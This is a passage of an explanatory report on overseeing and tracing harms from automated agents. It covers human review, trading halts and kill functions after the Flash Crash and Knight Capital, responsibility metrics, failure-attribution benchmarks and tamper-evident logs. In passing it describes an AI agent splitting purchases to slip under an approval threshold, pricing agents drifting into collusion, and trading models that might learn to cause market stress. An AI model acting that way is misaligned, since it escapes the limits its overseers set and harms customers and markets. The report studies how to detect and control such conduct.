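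A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone fits this explanation. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone where people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. So human review is likely to help most where people have information that the agent lacks, and may do harm where they have less information and override good decisions.

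After examining 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, Ben Green argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. A government can answer criticism of a biased algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and that official may then take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could go ahead.

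None of these experiments tested people overseeing a group of interacting agents. That job seems harder, since a reviewer may have to notice that two decisions, each acceptable on its own, conflict, as they did in the washing machine case. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most capable AI models are also becoming harder to oversee.

### Designing and auditing oversight

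Supporters of human oversight can reply that most of this evidence is about badly designed oversight, which organisations can test and improve. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to improve it with 199 people who made decisions with an AI's help. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation for it. Others had to do something first, such as make their own decision or wait for the suggestion to appear. These extra steps reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions but did not eliminate the problem. People also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so a firm that chose its approval screen based on staff preferences might choose badly.

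Firms can test human reviewers with planted errors, just as they can test AI checkers. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The refund firm could mix 100 bad offers into its reviewers' work over several months, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching customers. If the reviewers caught 60, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 50% and 70%. This would solve the problem with the override rate, because the firm would know how many planted offers the reviewers should have caught. Planting bad offers would also make errors less rare, which might keep the reviewers more alert.

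Suppose the agents make 10,000 offers a month, of which 1% are bad. If reviewers catch 60% of the bad offers, 40 still get through. The firm can decide whether that is acceptable, or add a fixed rule that blocks the most expensive mistakes. It can also decide whether the reviews are worth the staff time. If each review takes a minute, staff spend about 167 hours a month to stop 60 bad offers, or nearly three hours per bad offer stopped. That might be worthwhile for bank details or medical treatment, but probably not for ten-euro vouchers.

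These audits partly meet Green's demand for evidence. They also measure how well the overseers perform, which Article 14 doesn't directly require. Their main weakness is that a firm can plant only the errors it has thought of. Reviewers might catch nearly every inflated refund and still miss a new pattern that emerges between agents. To test for that, the firm could plant pairs of decisions that look reasonable separately but conflict when put together, such as an approved refund and its later cancellation. If different employees review the two agents, each would see only half of the conflict. To catch it, one person would need to see both decisions on the same screen, and more training wouldn't substitute for that.

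## Stopping a whole system: the rules of automated trading

Financial markets are one of the few places where someone can stop thousands of automated agents with different owners at once. US exchanges have had rules for halting the whole market since 1988. Trading algorithms react to one another's orders within fractions of a second, and two failures, one of a market and one of a single firm, show why markets need halting rules at more than one level.

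### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and mostly recovered within half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated. Their joint findings, published on 30 September, are on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

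The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, though it had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number.

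Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades very fast and keeps its holdings small. They soon began to sell, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The official report called this a "hot potato" effect.

This reselling counted as trading volume, so it made the fund's algorithm sell faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, the algorithm sells 5,400, even though nobody new wants to buy. High volume usually means that a market can absorb a large sale, but here it no longer did.

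By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, so one sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, has software to guard against such chains. It detected the danger and paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter or cancel orders during the pause, and trading resumed with an auction. Prices then stabilised, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

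The pause did not cover individual shares, where trading conditions worsened. Many firms' trading software had shut itself off because prices were moving strangely. Each shutdown was sensible for the firm, but their combined effect was to remove many of the remaining buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and some shares sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

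### The dispute over causes

The official report did not name the seller, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, according to CNNMoney (2010). The company denied disrupting the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily and the E-mini rose during its sale.

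The official figures partly support this defence. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, as prices fell. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it kept selling into a rising market until 2:51, which means it sold roughly 40,000 more during the recovery. The size of the order therefore can't explain the crash by itself, but the order could still have been the trigger, because the market was already nervous and buyers were growing scarce.

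Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never sent orders designed to execute immediately, but the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half of its orders were. In 2016, the London trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which US authorities said had contributed to the imbalance that day. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

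The most useful evidence for an assessor comes from *The Flash Crash*, in which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders, as a group, responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the earlier days. A test on 5 May could therefore have predicted the group's behaviour on 6 May quite well without giving any warning of a crash. The difference on 6 May was the amount of selling, because the fund was selling 75,000 contracts and all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000.

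The official report also used early analysis from the study, so the two are not fully independent. The study grouped trading accounts into categories, which could hide changes at individual firms.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, software at the US broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an incomplete software update.

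Knight was updating the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still had an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a signal that had once switched that function on. Knight had also moved the counter the old function used to detect when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. When 212 customer orders reached the server without the new code, it kept sending orders for shares Knight had already bought or sold.

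Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and nothing enforced it automatically. The unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped them in less than a second.

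Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Simply disconnecting the system would have been much safer than attempting a repair based on a wrong diagnosis.

The firm had assessed its controls the year before and concluded that they met the SEC's rule. According to the SEC, the assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't cover what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. An ethical risk assessment can fail in the same way if it starts from a firm's existing safeguards instead of the harms the firm could cause.

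Knight could have stopped its own failure, because all the faulty orders came from its servers. No single firm could have stopped the Flash Crash. Each could switch off only its own software, and doing so made the crash in individual shares worse.

### Limits and kill functions at the firm

The US rule that Knight broke requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more detailed. It requires a trading firm's software to block orders whose price, value or size falls outside limits the firm sets, and to count how often a strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. A counter like this could have stopped Knight's software even if no one understood the fault.

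Article 12 of the regulation requires a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to do this, though it need not be a single button. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

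A kill function can't undo completed trades. Knight's software made four million of them, and even with a kill function the firm would have been left with the positions it had built up before someone used it. The EU regulation also requires alerts within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average rate, the firm would have built up about $12 million of unwanted positions in that time, before anyone had read the alert. Firms therefore have to rely mainly on automatic limits, with the kill function to reduce the damage when those limits fail.

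Shutting down an algorithm can do harm, as the Flash Crash showed. The regulation therefore requires firms to be able to switch off an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions". An orderly shutdown is easier for one firm on a quiet day than for many firms at once.

Limits also fail if people can easily override them. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's software blocked part of the order and displayed warnings, but the trader overrode the warnings. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and prices fell sharply across the Nordic markets. After a review prompted by that crash, ESMA (2026) advised supervisors to distinguish between soft blocks, which a trader may override, and hard blocks, which no trader can override alone. It also wants limits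 on both the original order and the smaller orders that software splits it into. That would prevent an agent from evading an approval threshold by splitting its spending into orders just below it, as the purchasing agent did in the Gradient Institute's example.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges can act on orders from many firms at once. Since the Flash Crash, US exchanges have introduced price bands for individual shares. If a large company's share has averaged $100 over the past five minutes, it can normally trade only between $95 and $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

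The band moves with the average, so it catches sudden falls better than steady ones. A share that lost 1% a minute would stay about 2.5% below its five-minute average and never reach the edge of the band, even though it would lose 18% in 20 minutes. Market-wide circuit breakers address this weakness, at least when most shares fall together, because they compare the S&P 500 with the previous day's close.

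| Control | When it acts | Who triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's order limits | An order exceeds a limit set by the firm | The firm's software | Blocks the order |
| Firm's kill function (EU) | In an emergency, with no fixed threshold | The firm | Cancels open orders |
| CME's E-mini safeguard, as of 2010 | Stop orders would move the price by more than 6 index points | CME's software | Five-second pause |
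| US price band for a large company's share | The price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | The exchange that lists the share | Five-minute pause |
| US circuit breaker, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm | Automatic | All US share trading halts for 15 minutes |
| US circuit breaker, level 3 | The S&P 500 falls 20% at any time | Automatic | Trading ends for the day |

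The index fell more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, which would halt the market under today's 7% rule, but the thresholds at the time were higher. The SEC can also suspend all share trading for up to 90 days, unless the president disapproves. In Europe, each trading venue sets its own circuit breakers. Markets Media reported that ESMA sent the Commission draft rules in 2025 to make the venues' practices more consistent.

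### Whether halts calm markets

Trading halts give people time to check their systems, find money and decide what a share is worth. But critics worry about a "magnet effect". People who need to sell that day and expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and their sales bring the halt closer. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this argument in 1994.

The current US circuit breakers had their first real test in March 2020, when they halted trading on four days as fear of COVID-19 spread. Each halt followed a 7% fall. The index ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12% and 5.2%, so on three of the four it closed lower than when the halt began. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the system had "worked as intended" and thought that the halts had helped to calm the market, according to a New York Stock Exchange filing published by the SEC (2021).

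The record clearly shows that trading stopped and restarted on time. It is much weaker evidence that the halts calmed the market, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. March 2020 also offers little evidence about the magnet effect. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, so traders had hardly any time during the day's trading to see a halt coming.

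In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices hit the first threshold, and within minutes of reopening they hit the second. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. This fits the magnet effect, since investors who saw a 5% fall knew they might soon be unable to sell until the next day. But bad economic news was also driving prices down, so the rule may only have hastened a fall already under way.

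In a 2019 study, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that pauses in trading individual shares on Nasdaq interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but that prices were more volatile and trading cost more afterwards. Halts therefore seem more reliable for stopping a mechanical chain of orders, as in the E-mini, than for calming people who have real reasons to sell. A wide gap between thresholds probably also helps, because traders have less reason to fear that the next halt is close.

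### What financial authorities say about AI traders

An algorithm that learns could discover the magnet effect on its own and start selling ahead of halts. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the more worrying possibility that trading models might learn that they make more money during market stress, and act to make stress more likely. The committee also warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and all sell together. It did not report that either had happened.

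In a non-binding briefing from February 2026, ESMA applies the existing trading rules to AI. It treats retraining a machine-learning component as a change that may call for new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested one. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for following the rules and must be able to suspend the algorithm without asking the supplier. AI trading systems are not currently high-risk under the AI Act, so the trading rules matter more for them than the Act's high-risk duties.

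These controls apply in the same way whether an order comes from a simple formula or a language model. That is a strength, but it also means they miss harms that involve no unusual orders or sudden price moves, such as learned collusion. The FCA's expectations for agents go beyond order limits by covering customers' consent as well as firms' controls.

### What carries over to the open internet

Exchanges can enforce halts because every order has to pass through them. They know which member firm sent each order, and EU rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time. The E-mini also traded in only one place, so Kirilenko's team could study every trade. But agents in what Reid and colleagues call open environments can deal with one another by email, through websites or over payment networks, and nobody sees all of these interactions.

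Firm-level controls carry over best, because an organisation can apply them to its own agents wherever they operate. Besides capping refunds, the refund firm could have its support agent switch off after issuing an unusual number. The firm's kill function would need a list of everything the agent had started, including tasks it had passed to other agents. The firm could then cancel queued payments, but not recall emails already sent.

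Venue-level controls could work in an online marketplace with an operator. If Amazon had frozen any listing whose price doubled within a week, it would have stopped the two booksellers after three rounds. The operator could also copy a rule for brokers that give clients direct access to an exchange. These brokers must be able to cut off a client's orders and, if the client passes that access on to others, tell the others' orders apart, even without knowing who they are. A marketplace could give each visiting agent a code and require a known company to take responsibility for that agent. It could then block one harmful agent without excluding the rest or learning every owner's name.

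A circuit breaker for the whole internet is much harder to imagine, because there is no equivalent of the S&P 500 to set a threshold on and no authority that every agent has to obey. Cloud companies and model suppliers could each suspend many agents at once, but the others would carry on, just as shares kept falling while the E-mini was paused. A halt could also do more damage than it does on an exchange. Investors still own their shares when trading stops, whereas a patient whose booking agent stops halfway might lose an urgent appointment. Anyone with the power to stop such agents would therefore need to know which tasks can safely wait and who will take over the rest.

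## Tracing a harm to the agents that caused it

After someone has stopped a harmful system, investigators still have to find out which agents caused the harm. The obvious method is to ask, for each agent, whether the harm would have happened without it. This "but for" test works well when one agent acts alone, but it fails when several agents each did enough to cause the harm on their own.

Suppose a firm uses three agents to check invoices, and one approval is enough to release a payment. All three agents approve a fraudulent invoice for 40,000 euros. If any one of them had not approved it, the other two would still have released the money. A test that counts an agent as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it therefore identifies none of the three, even though the firm lost the money because they approved the invoice.

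### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure an action's degree of responsibility for an outcome instead of only asking whether the action caused it. The degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for the action to decide the outcome, or 0 if the action did not contribute.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five others had switched sides, the vote would have been 6 to 5, and one more switch would have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual result was 6 to 5, any voter in the majority could have reversed it alone, so k is 0 and each of the six scores 1, while the five who voted for the loser score 0.

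For the three invoice agents, the score depends on the approval rule:

| Approvals needed | Approvals given | k | Score of each agent that approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Three | 2 | 1/3 |
| Two | Three | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two | Two | 0 | 1 |
| Three | Three | 0 | 1 |

A firm that requires all three approvals therefore makes each agent fully responsible for a bad payment, because any one of them could have stopped it. The scores don't add up to 1, so the firm can't use them to divide the 40,000 euros. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

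The result also depends on how investigators describe the events. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock shatters it. The second child is not a cause, because the second rock hit nothing. Similarly, if the payment system released the money on the first approval and the other two arrived a second later, only the first agent caused the payment. An investigator who didn't know the order would give all three agents a score of 1/3.

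A shared language model can also be a cause of the harm. If all three agents run on the same model, and a flaw in it made them all approve the payment, correcting the model alone would have prevented the payment. The flaw therefore scores 1, while each approval still scores 1/3. An investigator who looked only at the agents would miss the most important cause.

### What the number leaves out

The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that an agent considered possible before acting. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. An investigator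 can also calculate blame from what a person should have known. A doctor who didn't know that a drug was dangerous for patients with high blood pressure might still be to blame if the danger was well documented.

Neither number reflects people's intentions, their duties, or what else they could have done and with what results. If one invoice agent's job was to detect fraud and the other two only checked the budget and the address, all three would still get the same score. A large contribution can also get the same score as a small one. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, and another adds 100, the porch collapses. It would have held if either load had been missing, so both people score 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving the contributions different weights in such cases.

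*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises a further objection, which a variant of the invoice example illustrates. Suppose a payment needs approval from either the senior agent or both junior agents, and all three approve. The senior agent could have blocked the payment with either junior, but the two juniors could not have blocked it without the senior agent. Each agent still scores 1/2, because each needed one other agent to change its decision.

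The paper's alternative uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the members of a group. The agents join a group one at a time, and each agent's share is the fraction of possible orders in which its arrival gives the group the power to block the payment. The senior agent's arrival does so in four of the six orders and each junior's in one, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These shares add up to 1 and reflect the senior agent's greater power, but they still do not account for knowledge or duty.

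### Blame for groups

Sometimes a group could have prevented a harm by coordinating, although no member could have prevented it alone. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too. Although together they killed the fish, each has almost no blame under an earlier definition of individual blame, because he had good reason to think that his own choice made no difference.

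Friedenberg and Halpern begin with the group and ask how far it could have reduced the probability of the harm, and at what cost. For each possible alternative, the group's blame is:

(reduction in probability) × (N − extra cost) / N

N sets how much the cost matters. The alternative with the highest result determines the group's blame, which the Shapley value then divides among the members.

Suppose the refund firm's two teams could have held a weekly meeting that cut the chance of conflicting decisions from 50% to 10%. If the meeting costs 200 and N is 1,000, their joint blame is 0.4 × (1 − 200/1,000) = 0.32. The support team could also have cut the chance to 40% by itself at no cost, so its individual blame is 0.1. The revenue team could not have lowered the chance by itself. Dividing the joint blame by Shapley value gives the support team 0.21 and the revenue team 0.11.

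An assessor would rarely know these probabilities and costs so exactly. The formula could also reward a firm for keeping its teams apart, since a group is blamed less when coordination costs more. Friedenberg and Halpern allow the assessor to use the beliefs and costs that society considers reasonable instead of the group's own. This partly solves the problem but requires a judgement about what is reasonable. They also discuss the philosopher David Cooper's objection that a group's responsibility can't always be divided, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient.

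*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018) adds the stricter condition that a group is to blame only if it knew that it could prevent the outcome and knew how. The refund firm's teams might meet this condition after the first few complaints, but rival firms whose pricing agents had drifted towards high prices might not, particularly if nobody had noticed the pattern.

### How well software finds the failing step

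All these calculations assume that investigators know what happened. Reconstructing it is difficult because an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains. A traditional program throws an error at the point of failure, but an agent may make a bad decision early and continue for many steps before the effects appear.

Researchers have tried using language models to read a multi-agent system's logs and identify the agent and step that caused a failure, a task they call failure attribution. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in which experts had marked the responsible agent and step. The best methods they tested identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

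Results have improved considerably since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results among the specialised methods it compares. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows what recent models achieve with ordinary prompts.

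| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Original method of reading the whole log at once | 60% | 16% | 48% | 5% |
| Liao and colleagues' method | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ordinary prompt | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary prompt | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

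On short logs, which average about nine steps, a random guess finds the right step more often than the original method did. The longest of the other logs have well over 100 steps.

Liao and colleagues' method starts where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer, and works backwards through the steps that supplied information to it. A language model then marks where an error entered, where other agents passed it on, and where it was corrected. The method also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It selects up to four suspect steps and asks the model, for each, whether correcting it would have made the task succeed. Most of the reported results use GPT-4o, an old model, and three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method.

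The last two rows of the table are not strictly comparable with the others, because their percentages are consistent with a test on only about half of the logs. Opus 4.8's 39% on long logs appears to be 11 correct answers out of 28, so its true rate could plausibly be between about 24% and 58%. It is therefore unclear whether the specialised method still has any advantage over a good current model.

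Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the best ordinary prompt found the right step in 14% of short logs, while a simple statistical classifier applied to the model's internal activity found it in 48%. Part of that advantage may come from the fact that the classifier was trained on logs with known answers.

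Even the best of these results is too weak to establish which agents caused a harm. At 39% accuracy, the software would point to the wrong step in 61 of every 100 long logs. It could still help an investigator decide where to look first.

#### Problems with the answer key

The experts who labelled the Who&When logs marked the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. This is another version of the "but for" test, and it fails in the same way. If one agent misreads the amount on an invoice and another independently enters the wrong bank account, correcting either mistake still leaves a bad payment, so by this definition no step caused the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such design choices explain much of the poor performance. Its own benchmark considers each failure from several perspectives and also requires models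 to give reasons and say what the agent should have done.

The experts also relied on judgment, without rerunning the system, to decide what a correction would have achieved. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that has the agent repeat a step many times and measures how much the results change. For example, if 80% of runs fail after the original step and 30% fail after a fresh attempt at it, the step made a large difference. When steps affect one another, the software uses the Shapley value to divide the effect among them. So far its developers have checked it against artificial cases with known causes. Replay would be harder in an open environment, where an investigator can't ask a customer or another firm's agent to repeat a conversation as if it had never happened.

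*Who&When Pro* avoids disputed labels by creating failures deliberately. It replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, producing 12,326 failed runs with known causes. But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, especially since failures become subtler as agents improve.

Failure attribution might not help the customer with the broken washing machine, because it looks for the step that made a task fail, and both refund agents completed their own tasks. An investigator would first have to treat the customer's loss as the failure, and then obtain both agents' logs.

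### Logs, identities and records of delegation

Investigators need logs that nobody can change unnoticed. A common design gives each record a hash, a short code computed from the record's contents and the previous record's hash. If someone later alters a record, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that follow. An insider could recalculate the whole chain, so the firm should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party. Hashes only help detect changes made after a record is written, so they would not show that an agent had logged a false reason for a refund.

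Each record also has to identify the agent reliably. A digital signature can show which agent's key signed a message, though anyone who steals the key can sign too. The support agent may have different instructions and memories in June than it had in January, so besides the agent's name, the log should include the versions of the model, instructions and memory in use. It should also identify the person or company responsible for the agent.

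When agents hand work to one another, investigators also need to know who authorised what. Suppose a customer tells a personal agent to spend up to 300 euros on a return flight. The personal agent passes this on to a booking agent as 300 euros each way, and the booking agent pays 550. The payment log would show only that the booking agent spent the money, but a record of the instructions given to each agent would show that the personal agent had changed the limit.

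Technical standards for identifying agents are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents and asked for comments. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that other controls depend on. Firms can give their own agents identities, but a firm that receives a message from an unknown agent has no generally accepted way to find out who operates that agent.

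Organisations must also agree to share their records. If a chain of events runs through four firms, and each has a 90% chance of keeping and releasing a usable log, investigators will get all four logs only about 66% of the time. An agreement could specify which events to record, how long to keep the logs, how to label a shared transaction and who may request the logs after a harm. Without common labels and accurate clocks, even complete logs might not show which agent acted first.

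#### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Detailed logs can cause harm. The refund firm's logs would contain customers' complaints and bank details, and a thief could learn more from them than from the agent. They would also reveal the firm's instructions and how far it is willing to negotiate. Sharing pricing agents' logs, like giving advance notice of updates, could help competitors keep prices high. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifiable audits and access to user logs among the field's unsolved problems, and defines access as obtaining information without an unacceptable loss of privacy.

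One compromise is to share only hashes and keep the full records private, but ordinary hashes don't always hide the data. If a record contains only a refund amount between 1 and 5,000 euros, an outsider can calculate all 5,000 possible hashes and see which one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this. But a hash can only confirm a record that somebody still has. If the firm deletes the original, the hash proves that a record existed but doesn't show what the agent did.

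It therefore seems best for each firm to keep its full logs for a limited time and give outsiders only keyed hashes in normal operation. After a serious harm, the firms could release the relevant records to an independent investigator, who would publish the findings but not the trade secrets. The investigator could use the hashes to check whether a firm had changed its logs. A firm could still refuse to release its records, so a contract or law would need to require it.

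### Alqithami's "adaptive accountability" system

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes tracing and correcting agents while they run, without waiting for an investigation. A longer version, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025), describes the design and tests in more detail.

Each agent sends a short record containing hashes of its observation and action, along with the reward it received. The system stores these records in a tamper-evident ledger and uses Granger tests to look for influence between events. These tests check whether one series of events helps to predict another, which doesn't prove causation. For example, two agents that react to the same news at different speeds could appear to influence each other.

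The system then traces the paths from each agent's actions to a harmful event. A path with n links has a weight of 0.8ⁿ, and an agent's responsibility score is its share of the total weight. If one agent is one link away and another is three links away, their weights are 0.8 and 0.512, so they get about 61% and 39%. The scores add up to 100%, but they measure closeness to the event, not whether an agent could have prevented it. Three invoice agents that were all one link away would each get a third, whichever approval rule the firm used.

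A detector adds up departures from normal behaviour. Suppose a measure of unfairness is normally 2, the detector tolerates an excess of 1, and the alarm sounds when the total passes 10. If the measure rises to 5, the detector adds 2 at each step and sounds the alarm at the sixth. The system first reduces the rewards of the agents with the highest scores. If they continue, it adds a small program that blocks forbidden actions, and it can also restrict communication between agents that seem to be colluding. After three separate alarms within five minutes, it stops all learning and alerts a human operator.

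#### Results of the simulations

Alqithami tested the system in 87,480 simulated runs of two simple games. In one, agents request shares of a limited resource and break a rule if they take too much. In the other, they break a rule if they contribute too little to a common fund. The main tests used 10, 50 or 100 agents, and in some runs up to 10% of them were malicious.

Agents that learned with the system broke rules less often than agents that learned without it in 96% of the 324 combinations of settings. The median reduction was a modest 11.9%. In a standard version of the resource game with 50 agents, the rate of rule-breaking fell from 0.754 to 0.626, so violations remained very common. With 500 agents and no malicious ones, the reduction was only 1.5%.

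Tracing worked better than correction. When 10% of the agents were malicious and the system produced a score, the agent with the highest score was malicious 97% of the time. The median delay before an alarm was 71 steps. But the rules in these games apply to each agent's own request or contribution, so the culprits are easier to identify than in a case like that of the refund agents, where neither breaks a rule.

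Alqithami also tested parts of the system separately in the resource game. The software that blocks forbidden actions produced almost all of the benefit, and reducing rewards by itself made no clear difference. The weak effect of reducing rewards is a problem for the paper's main theoretical guarantee, which relies on penalties large enough to outweigh what a malicious agent gains. Without the responsibility scores, the full system did no better than no system, so tracing helped by directing the corrections to particular agents.

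A fixed limit on every agent's actions did much better, preventing all violations and producing higher total rewards. Such a limit works only if someone can define the forbidden action in advance, as Alqithami could in both games. The system would be more valuable for harms that nobody can define so simply, but the tests included no such harms.

The first version reported a significant reduction in inequality between agents, but the effects in the longer version are mixed. With 50 agents in the standard resource game, inequality in what they received rose slightly.

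#### Distance from real deployments

The simulations used an ordinary event log in place of the cryptographic ledger, so they don't show whether the ledger would work under attack or at full speed. Alqithami estimates that a million steps with 100 agents would take 492 megabytes, but the paper's formula gives about 6.6 gigabytes. The larger amount is still easy to store, though it covers only the short records, not the original observations an investigator would need.

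To protect privacy, Alqithami recommends deleting the original data once its hashes are in the ledger. An auditor could then see that one agent had probably influenced another, but not what it had read or done. Alqithami also warns that penalties could make agents too cautious, and recommends that auditors check whether the responsibility scores treat some groups unfairly.

The agents in these tests were simple learners that chose amounts in a game. Language-model agents exchange text and use tools, and someone would have to express a harm such as "the customer was misled" as a number before the detector could monitor it. The system also needs the authority to change any agent's rewards or software. The refund firm could grant that authority over its own two agents, but not over the agents its customers send.

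## Whether anyone is morally responsible

Complete logs can show which agents caused a loss without settling whether anyone deserves blame for it. Every person involved may have known too little, or had too little control, to be at fault.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that such cases would become more common as machines learned to adapt. The argument has four steps:

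1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets both conditions. The operator knows from the manual what the machine does in normal use and answers for that. If it does anything else, the manufacturer answers.
3. A machine that learns in use can act on rules that its manufacturer never wrote and its operator can't foresee.
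4. Some of the harms it causes therefore have no one to blame.

Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is responsible. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day an executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses a meeting, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but couldn't have predicted this wait. The wait isn't necessarily a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

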